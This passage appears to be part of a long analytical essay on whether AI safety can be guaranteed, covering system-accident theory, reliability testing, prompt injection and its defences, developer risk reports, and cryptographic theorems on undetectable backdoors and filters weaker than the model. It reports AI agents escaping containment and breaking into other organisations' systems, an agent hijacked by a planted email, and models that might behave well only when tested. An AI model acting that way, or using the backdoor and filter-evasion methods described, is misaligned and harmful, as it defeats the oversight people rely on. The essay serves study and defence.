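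In July, during an evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their containment and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the agents did this by chaining several exploits. As in Perrow's cases, several weaknesses combined in a way that the defenders had not prevented, but here the agents, rather than chance, combined them. This could make Perrow's argument stronger for AI than for reactors, because an agent that searches for weaknesses can find combinations that would almost never occur by accident.

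*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a blog post by a reliability specialist, predicts a more typical system accident. Companies will let AI agents repair faults in their computer systems, and one day the agents will misunderstand a fault and make it worse. The engineers who step in will have to understand both the original problem and the agents' repairs, perhaps while the agents are still at work. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly made a fault worse when they cut back the cooling water. The post also predicts that agents will fix many other faults.

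Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show the same warning signs as NASA before Challenger, including commercial or political pressure and a habit of treating each success as proof of safety. They admit that "consistency is not proof", since the same facts would fit companies that are learning. They propose checking whether changes to safety policies follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest slipping standards. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, stress that people usually knew of the hazards behind famous disasters and failed to act. If AI accidents are like that, they are preventable, and Perrow's theory does not apply to them.

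*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment "requires an account of the relevant interactions". Most attempts so far have relied on an analogy instead.

### Machines that sustain themselves

Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI risk, has published a much more sweeping argument and credits its technical content to Forrest Landry. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory of the same name, concludes that it is "impossible in principle" to build a self-sufficient population of machines that is compatible with biological life. If that is right, the only way to be safe from artificial general intelligence would be never to build it.

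The argument concerns machines that can make and repair their own parts without people. It has four main premises, which appear in Ellen's post *The convergent dynamic we missed* and in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*:

1. The machines' parts affect their surroundings in countless ways, and no method of control can detect and correct most of these effects.
2. Some effects help the parts that cause them to survive or multiply, so those parts become more common.
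3. The physical conditions that machines need are incompatible with those that living things need.
4. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.

These are supposed to imply that the machines will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever values their designers gave them. For example, some factories might happen to give off a gas that removes oxygen from the air. Their machines would rust less and last longer, so over time there would be more of these machines and less oxygen. This could happen even if no machine had it as a goal. Ellen's post contrasts the process with instrumental convergence, the better-known idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation as a means to those goals. Because the danger here comes from selection among a machine's parts rather than from its plans, giving the machine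 good goals might not prevent it.

The first premise is plausible, since nobody tracks most of the effects of an ordinary factory, but it is not enough for the conclusion. To keep people alive, a control system only has to hold certain quantities within limits, such as temperature, oxygen and the level of poisons. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking the molecules in the air. Suppose the machines add one unit of harmful change each year, and their controls then remove half of the total. The amount left is 0.5 after one year, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it never reaches 1. But any change that the controls miss altogether accumulates without limit.

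Landry and Ellen therefore need a proof that some lethal change will always escape correction, however good the controls are. Landry has appealed to Rice's theorem, but the theorem is about a checker that must judge every possible program, and these controls would only have to manage particular machines. Landry and Ellen also need to support the word "eventually". As with nuclear plants, a small yearly risk makes disaster almost certain over time if it stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough.

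Readers of Ellen's post *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* raised a similar objection. One called the argument a plausible scenario rather than a syllogism. In another passage, the objection is that the "logical necessity" is unclear, given that the machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that this objection is about what robots would decide, whereas the theory is about effects that nobody plans. Defenders of the theory add that even if some machines left, others would stay. These replies reasonably answer the point about the solar system, but they don't show that the outcome is necessary. The argument does give a reason to worry about a machine economy that nobody could correct, and that worry doesn't depend on a claim of impossibility.

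### What would count against each argument

No observation could refute the halting theorem. A critic would have to find a mistake in the proof, or show that it doesn't apply to the system in question. The arguments in this section are open to evidence, though in practice some of it would be very hard to get:

| Argument | What would count against it | Why this is hard to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow's theory | Systems classed in advance as complex and tightly coupled have no more system accidents than others | System accidents are rare, and people disagree about which accidents qualify |
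| High-reliability theory | Organisations with the recommended habits have as many disasters as similar ones without them | Researchers have mostly studied organisations with good records |
| Landry and Ellen's argument | A design or mathematical model that meets the premises but keeps conditions liveable | No self-sustaining population of machines exists, and the theory sets no date for the disaster |

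Landry and Ellen's claim covers every possible design, as a theorem would, so a single counterexample would refute it, whereas Perrow's theory could still hold if one plant, or even many, proved safe. At the time of Three Mile Island, the world had fewer than 35 reactor-years of experience with plants that large. Even without an accident, that record would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that accidents happened less than about once in twelve reactor-years.

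Researchers could gather some kinds of evidence about AI much faster. They could run the same group of agents thousands of times with an error planted in one agent's output, and measure how far the error spreads with and without pauses or human checks between the agents. That would directly test whether tight coupling makes failures worse. It would reveal less about accidents caused by combinations of faults nobody has thought to plant.

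## Whether preventing catastrophe needs a guarantee without exceptions

Most theorems that people cite about AI rule out only a perfect guarantee. Alfonseca and colleagues, for example, concede that a harm checker's error rate could be arbitrarily small, though not zero. How much these theorems matter for safety therefore depends on whether people can tolerate a small residual risk, the chance of failure that remains after every available safeguard is in place.

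Yampolskiy thinks a safety guarantee can't allow exceptions where extinction is possible, because there is no partial safety. Humanity does either survive or not, but the chance of extinction can be higher or lower, and one in a million is far better than one in ten. People already live with some chance of extinction from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Refusing to build a technology is also risky if the technology might have prevented some other disaster. Every option carries some risk, so demanding zero risk can't help anyone choose.

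A more serious version of Yampolskiy's worry is that the highest risk people could reasonably accept may be so low that nobody can achieve it, or nobody can show that they have.

### How small the rate has to be

If a system fails once per million uses on average, a billion uses will produce about 1,000 failures. A thousand wrong birthdays are a nuisance, a thousand wrong drug doses are a scandal, and if any failure could end civilisation, then even one is too many. With p for the failure rate and n for the number of uses,

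> chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on average once per billion uses, the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses is 63 per cent. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, the failure rate has to be below about one per 100 billion uses.

The same formula gives the number of tests needed to confirm a rate. A system that fails at rate p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that is below 5 per cent and a tester sees no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower than p. This takes about 3/p trials:

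| Failure rate | Expected failures in a billion uses | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | 3 million |
| One in a billion | 1 | 3 billion |
| One in 100 billion | 0.01 | 300 billion |

A chatbot company with 100 million users reaches three billion trials once each user has used the chatbot 30 times. It is harder to judge whether each trial was a failure and to make sure the trials resemble future use.

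Most failures don't cause a disaster by themselves, because other safeguards have to fail as well. If a filter catches 999 in every 1,000 of a system's failures, the rate of harm is a thousand times lower than the rate of failure. A modestly reliable system with a modest filter could then meet a very strict target. But this calculation holds only if the filter catches the most dangerous failures as reliably as the rest, and engineers have found that kind of assumption very hard to confirm.

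### What testing can show about critical software

Butler and Finelli examined the problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), when computers were taking over the controls of aircraft. They considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. A tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

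Cheap computing has shortened the wait a little. Running a million simulated copies would cut it to about 14 months, though the result would depend on how closely the simulation matched real flight.

Fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than a tenth of 1 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed. But each bug is rarer than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

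Another approach is to have separate teams write their own versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run in a given hour is about one in 93 million. If they always fail on the same inputs, the chance is about one in 280, and the majority output is no more reliable than a single version's.

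John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. The versions failed together much more often than that assumption predicts, apparently because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

A test that finds no shared failures wouldn't show that the versions fail independently either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and pairs fail together a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Someone who ran the system for 100 years would still probably see no joint failure.

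Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a long run without failures. If the person begins with no view about the failure rate, and the system has run for t hours, then

> chance of s more hours without a failure = t / (t + s)

A system that has run perfectly for a year thus has an even chance of getting through another year. To believe that its chance of failing in the next hour is one in a billion, someone would need to have watched it run perfectly for about 114,000 years, or to have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

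These are limits on what people can know about a system, which may be much better than anyone can show. Butler and Finelli predicted that, without a major change in methods, computers in life-critical uses would almost certainly cause major disasters increasingly often. This did not happen in commercial aviation. Airliners now rely on software far more than they did in 1993, and their rate of fatal accidents is much lower.

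### What aviation does instead

American regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They don't ask the manufacturer to demonstrate this rate for software, and the main software standard, DO-178C, gives no failure rate for software that meets it. Under the standard, the manufacturer first decides how bad the consequences would be if a piece of software failed. For the most critical software, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. They must also run tests showing that every condition in every decision affects the outcome, and have people other than the programmers check much of the work.

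Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The Airbus A320, for instance, uses two kinds of flight computer, from different manufacturers and with different processors and software. These differences remove some obvious ways for the computers to fail together, though they don't prove that the computers fail independently.

The method depends on people correctly identifying what could go wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had classed a malfunction of this software as less than catastrophic, so the strictest requirements did not apply. The software worked as specified in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

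Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, takes aviation as a model for AI but doesn't recommend copying its numerical target. AI developers don't have a long accident record for estimating rates, the ways a general-purpose system can fail are poorly defined, and the systems and their uses keep changing. Navaie argues instead that the more severe and irreversible the possible harm, the stronger the evidence for a safety claim should be. This principle is sensible but doesn't tell a developer when the evidence is strong enough. Engineers also can't trace requirements through a trained network as they can through a flight-control program.

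### When somebody chooses the worst case

All the calculations so far treat failures as chance events. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in a billion. Ordinary users will hardly ever see it, but someone who finds that question can ask it every day, and for that person the failure rate is 100 per cent. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, simple checkers likewise did well on random programs but badly on programs written to defeat them.

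An AI system might also choose when to fail. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves badly only at other times, it will pass even three billion trials. A safe model and a concealing one would both pass, so a pass rules out only models that misbehave openly and doesn't change the odds between the other two. Navaie therefore goes slightly too far in warning that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of such deception. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish a safe model from a concealing one, but a different kind of evidence might, such as a way of reading a model's intentions from its internal workings.

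Averages can mislead even when nobody is trying to cause trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were being tested on their hacking skills and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

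Anthropic found three of the four cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. The fourth was in a group of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The resulting rate is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first. It is lower because the wider search added many transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely, not because the models had become safer. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, so neither rate helps much in predicting what a model would do in the next misconfigured test.

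If an adversary can find the worst case, it is often more useful to assume the failure will happen and to limit the damage. A bank doesn't need to know how often thieves will guess a customer's PIN if the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong attempts and pays out no more than a few hundred pounds a day.

### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is the clearest case of this problem in AI systems that people already use. Someone places instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. For example, if a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, an applicant might include an instruction to approve theirs.

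*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains why prompt injection is hard to stop. Its author, David C, is a technical director there. In SQL injection, an older attack, a website mixes what a visitor types with its own database commands, so the database may run part of the visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such division, because it receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next.

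Developers can defend against prompt injection by training a model to prioritize its user's instructions, marking which parts of the text are data, or trying to detect attacks. According to David C, all these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. People who run systems built on these models should treat it as a residual risk.

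This is a judgement about how current models work, and David C doesn't present it as a theorem. Somebody may design a model that takes in instructions and data through separate channels. But even a perfect separation would not suit every task, because users sometimes want a model to follow instructions in what it reads, such as the requests in their manager's latest email. The model then has to judge which instructions the user would endorse, and it can get that wrong.

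OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and calls it unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI trained a model to attack the Atlas agent, to find weaknesses before outsiders did. In one test, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks it had found, but the post gives no success rate for attacks on either version.

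In a more recent shutdown experiment by Biyani and colleagues, the seven models obeyed 29 per cent of planted requests to stop when they could not check who had sent them. This figure isn't a general measure of prompt injection, because stopping is usually safe, and a cautious model might obey a false request to stop but refuse one to send money. On the other hand, the planted requests were not adapted to the models' defences, whereas attackers in the public competition that Vassilev cites could adapt their attacks and nearly always succeeded.

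### Designs that limit the damage

David C advises developers to ask what an attacker could do with direct control of every tool the model can use, and then to restrict those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A simple rule that emerged from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is that a model reading someone's material should have no more privileges than that person. An agent summarising emails from strangers therefore couldn't send messages or move money. An instruction planted in an email could still spoil the summary but do little else.

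Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a more elaborate design in 2025, which works in three steps:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never sees emails or web pages, so nothing in them can change the plan.
2. Another model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. It can't use any tools.
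3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before each action, it checks a set of rules, for example that a confidential file may go only to people who already have access to it.

Planted text can't add a step to the plan, however persuasive it is. It can still supply a false date or address, but the rules in the third step limit the harm that could do. The design completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. That is a moderate loss in exchange for a guarantee that holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet. However, the design suits tasks that someone can plan in advance, and works poorly when the agent must decide what to do next from what it has just read.

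This approach treats a language model the way seL4 treats untrusted programs. Where no such restriction is practical, David C suggests that a language model may not be a good choice for tasks where the remaining security risk is unacceptable.

Developers may not take that advice. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after websites came to depend on databases without adequate protection. They became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better tools and safer defaults. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course, and it may have no equally complete remedy.

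### What developers claim about their most capable models

AI companies don't claim to have guarantees about their most capable models. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for a similar risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment.

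Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a structured argument that rates each claim in words, such as "very unlikely". One of its main claims concerns misalignment, meaning that a model has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. The company considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe, unnoticed form of misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It gives four arguments for this, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

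Combining weaker arguments into a stronger one is reasonable, but as with the three voting programs, the benefit depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of four arguments would fail to reveal a dangerous model one time in five. If they fail independently, all four would fail together one time in 625. If the same disguise defeats them all, they would still fail together one time in five. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could weaken the evidence from both its alignment tests and its experience with earlier models, which presumably rests partly on similar tests.

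METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

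Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing and they kept all their conclusions. The review is still the most informative evidence here, because it shows that the case for safety rested mainly on the model's limited abilities. A model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals. This argument weakens as models become more capable, so a company that relies on it will need better evidence about goals and safeguards to keep the same rating.

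In November METR examined another part of the report, on the risk that models will speed up AI research so much that no one can manage it. This time it had access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already passed the level Anthropic had set as an early warning. One difficulty is that the company's best tests were no longer informative, because its models now did so well on them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company therefore rated this risk "low" with noticeably less conviction than before.

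The blog post also mentions an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's automated filters, which the company did not notice at the time. After finding it, Anthropic raised its rating for an existing category of chemical and biological risk. Estimates of residual risk depend on safeguards working, and this filter was not fully working during those months.

Outside reviews like METR's seem to be uncommon in AI safety research. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their own limitations but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and one person did all the coding, so this is only weak evidence about the field.

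### People offer no guarantee either

Nobody can prove that a surgeon will never harm a patient on purpose, or that an officer with access to nuclear weapons will never go mad. Smith (2026), in *The Guarantee Is a Chimera*, holds that neural networks fail for the same reasons people do. Society already relies on people who might do terrible things, so it seems odd to reject an AI because it might do them too.

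This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a missing proof is enough to condemn a system, but it doesn't establish that AI is as safe as people are. Societies have long experience of how people go wrong, and they rarely rely on one person's good character. They divide power among many people, have them check each other, and punish those they catch. These arrangements work largely because people differ, so if one guard has taken a bribe, the others usually haven't.

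Copies of an AI model don't differ in that way. If a company employs 1,000 human guards, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of turning traitor in a given year, it should expect about one traitor a year. The chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in nine million. The company could instead use 1,000 copies of an AI model, installing a new model each year. If each model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw that makes every copy turn traitor, the expected number of traitors is still one a year. But when a model has the flaw, all 1,000 copies turn traitor and no loyal guards are left to stop them.

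Rules that require two people to approve a dangerous action lose their value for the same reason when copies of one AI model replace the people. If each of two officers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of approving something terrible, and they decide independently, the chance that both approve it is one in a million. If two copies of the same model each have that one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance that both approve it could be as high as one in a thousand.

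These examples exaggerate a real difference between people and copies. People also follow the same orders, believe the same rumours and, as Knight and Leveson found, make the same mistakes. Copies of a model don't always act alike, because they receive different inputs and most chatbots' outputs are partly random. A company could also have models from different developers check one another. That probably helps, but the models are trained on much of the same text and by similar methods, so someone would have to measure how often they fail together.

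Copying also has advantages for safety. A tester can put one copy through three billion trials and learn something about all of them, whereas nobody can test a surgeon that way. Once developers find a flaw, they can correct it in every copy at once, but a hospital has to retrain its surgeons one by one to correct a common error, and some will keep making it.

Whether these advantages outweigh the danger depends on what the first serious failure does. If an agent sends a resignation letter that its user didn't write, the user can explain the mistake, and the developer can change the agent before many others are harmed. For that kind of harm, a failure rate well above zero can be acceptable, and the rate usually falls as people learn. An AI that released a deadly virus, or gained control of the computers needed to correct it, would leave no such chance to limit the harm. For systems with that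 much power, people would need strong evidence of safety before the first failure, when testing is least informative. They can reduce the need for that evidence by withholding the power, for instance by leaving the final decision to people who don't all rely on the same model for advice.

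## Whether results that rest on unproved assumptions count as impossibility

People who don't trust an AI model can inspect it before they use it, or put a filter between it and the world. Cryptographers have proved that both precautions can fail against a model built to defeat them. Unlike the halting theorem, these results are conditional, because each assumes without proof that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. In the autumn of 2026, AI models helped to overturn several assumptions of this kind, so it matters which assumption each theorem uses.

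### Backdoors that no inspection finds

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company could hide a backdoor in the model that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan by changing a few digits of an application, such as the pence in the amount. Tests on past applications would not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits.

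Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a more thorough inspection may not help. If the bank can only run the model, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no polynomial-time tester will find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist.

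Two further theorems cover a bank that can see everything, including the model's weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method needs. For a simple method called random Fourier features, no efficient inspector can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The same holds for small networks with one hidden layer, provided that nobody can quickly find a planted clique, which is a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random social network.

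Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their proof for a bank with full access is narrower, covering two simple learning methods but not, for example, large language models. They call the result a proof of concept.

The bank may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. It could supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the company trained the model as agreed, though producing the proof takes much more work than the training. This doesn't help if the bank is paying for the company's expertise and has no agreed method to check against. The bank could instead add random noise to each application before the model processes it, but it must know roughly how large the secret changes are to choose the right amount of noise. A little extra training is unreliable because the company can make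 the signature-based backdoor survive it.

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data is in a much weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of such examples. Training the model to recognise the attacker's trigger is a way of learning that trigger, so a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by repeating the training. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

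Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret trigger, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. With a cryptographic trigger, neither did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get before an attack.

### Filters weaker than the model

AI companies often screen prompts with a filter that uses much less computation than the main model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this can fail. For any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a model and an attacker whose prompts make that model produce harmful outputs, but no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell those prompts from the innocent ones. The filter can't block everything, because it has to let innocent prompts through.

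This theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that are quick to seal but take a fixed amount of computing to open. The model has enough time to open the message and follow the instructions inside, but the filter does not.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to any efficient filter, even one slower than the model, in two situations. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the extension requires one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). If the model has a public key, it requires public-key encryption. They also prove that for every model there is a second model, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter that checks outputs can distinguish them from the first model's.

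Ball and colleagues conclude from these theorems that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but they prove only that some models defeat every such filter. The model in the main proof solves puzzles hidden in its prompts and obeys whatever instructions it finds inside. They accept that this is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Milder versions of their attack already work. Vassilev's collection of jailbreaks includes requests drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters, which a capable model may be able to read when a simple filter can't.

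The main theorem doesn't apply if a company gives the filter as much computing time as the model, at perhaps twice the cost. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would be as hard to trust as the model, and that anyone who did trust it could use it in place of the model. But a filter only has to approve or refuse, and it needs no access to tools, so it has fewer ways to do harm. The theorem also doesn't cover a monitor that reads the model's internal workings after the model has opened the puzzle.

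Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that no filter can reduce the rate of harm to zero for ordinary models either. They assume that safety training makes harmful outputs rarer but never impossible, and that a filter can query the model at most q times per prompt. A filter that refuses every prompt is a counterexample, unless the filter has to pass on something the model wrote.

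With that restriction, the proposition holds without any unproved assumption when the filter chooses among q samples, since all q could be harmful. But the remaining risk may be tiny. If each of a model's answers to a prompt has a 1 in 10 chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that 16 answers are all harmful is 1 in 10 quadrillion.

Dutt and colleagues also measured how much harm remained in practice. These are the shares of outputs they counted as harmful when a filter picked the answer that looked least risky:

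| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret this as a plateau above zero, but the rates were still falling when the experiment stopped. If each of the smallest model's answers to every prompt had independently had a 42 per cent chance of being harmful, a perfect filter choosing from 16 answers would have failed on about one prompt in a million. The remaining harm must come largely from prompts to which the model nearly always gave a harmful answer, or from the filter's mistakes. The filter and the researchers' own harm labels both relied mainly on keywords, so the experiment is weak evidence about what better filters could do. Dutt and colleagues don't claim that alignment is impossible.

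### Hypotheses that failed in 2026

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. After decades of failing to find a method with a smaller exponent, researchers adopted the hypothesis that none exists and used it to argue that many other problems are hard. They did the same with the hypothesis that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps.

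*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses in October. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and extended it. Claude also checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean. The exponent fell only from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For 3SUM on a billion numbers, that would save less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if the new method had no extra overhead.

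Several other hypotheses were refuted at the same time, because researchers had spent years proving that a fast method for one of these problems would give fast methods for others. They had meant these links as evidence that the problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams found a fast method for a problem about triangles in networks, which many had considered one of the most reliably hard in the field. A large number of conditional results can therefore be less reassuring than it seems if they all depend on a few connected assumptions.

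The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that the time needed to solve satisfiability problems with at most three variables in each condition must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithms' running time grows slightly more slowly, but only on enormous inputs. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2 to the power of 131,071 variables or clauses, which no computer could store. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's version in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* so that, in one simple case, it would overtake the best older methods at about 2 to the power of 420 clauses, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

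Hundreds of published results had relied on this hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them still hold under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, with slightly smaller exponents. Researchers can often repair a conditional result this way, by switching to a weaker assumption. Yao's claim that verifying an AI is coNP-complete already uses one of the weakest, that P differs from NP, and none of these refutations affects it.

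### Which assumptions the AI theorems use

The lattice assumption is closer to the AI theorems. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on lattice problems. Designers often give their lattices extra algebraic structure, which makes the systems faster but could help an attacker. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm beats older attacks only when a quantity called the degree is extremely large. The American standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

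The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of two of these standards. The group expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether improvements will threaten systems in use. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and its other results strengthened the theory behind them. The group treats this as meaningful evidence that systems based on such lattices are secure.

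The theorems about backdoors and filters come through these events largely intact:

| Theorem | Assumption | Effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in any model, if inspectors can only run it | Secure digital signatures exist | None known: some signature schemes use structured lattices, but the theorem needs only one secure scheme |
| Backdoor with random Fourier features, under full inspection | Lattice problems are hard | Slightly better supported, because these lattices have no special structure |
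| Backdoor in small random networks, under full inspection | Finding a planted clique is hard | None known |
| Prompt filters faster than the model, and output filters | Time-lock puzzles exist | None known |
| Any efficient prompt filter, if attacker and model share a key | One-way functions exist | None known |
| Any efficient prompt filter, if the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | None known |

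Most of these theorems assume only that no polynomial-time method solves the problem. The refuted hypotheses made much more precise claims about running times. Reducing a running time from n² to n^1.9992 replaces one polynomial with another, and the new satisfiability methods are still far slower than polynomial time.

Time-lock puzzles are the most exposed to a failed assumption, because they need a task that nobody can do in much less than a stated time. The best-known puzzle requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can skip most of the work. A large quantum computer could find them, so it would defeat this puzzle, although other time-lock puzzles might survive.

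Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new threat to algorithms "currently in use" but declined to name the algorithms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the threat affects any assumption in the table.

### What a failed assumption would change

If someone broke one of these assumptions, the bank would be no better at finding backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone who could detect their lattice-based backdoor could also solve hard lattice problems, but their proof doesn't show how to turn a method for solving those problems into a detector. Someone would still have to invent the detector, and it would be useless if it were as slow as the new satisfiability algorithms.

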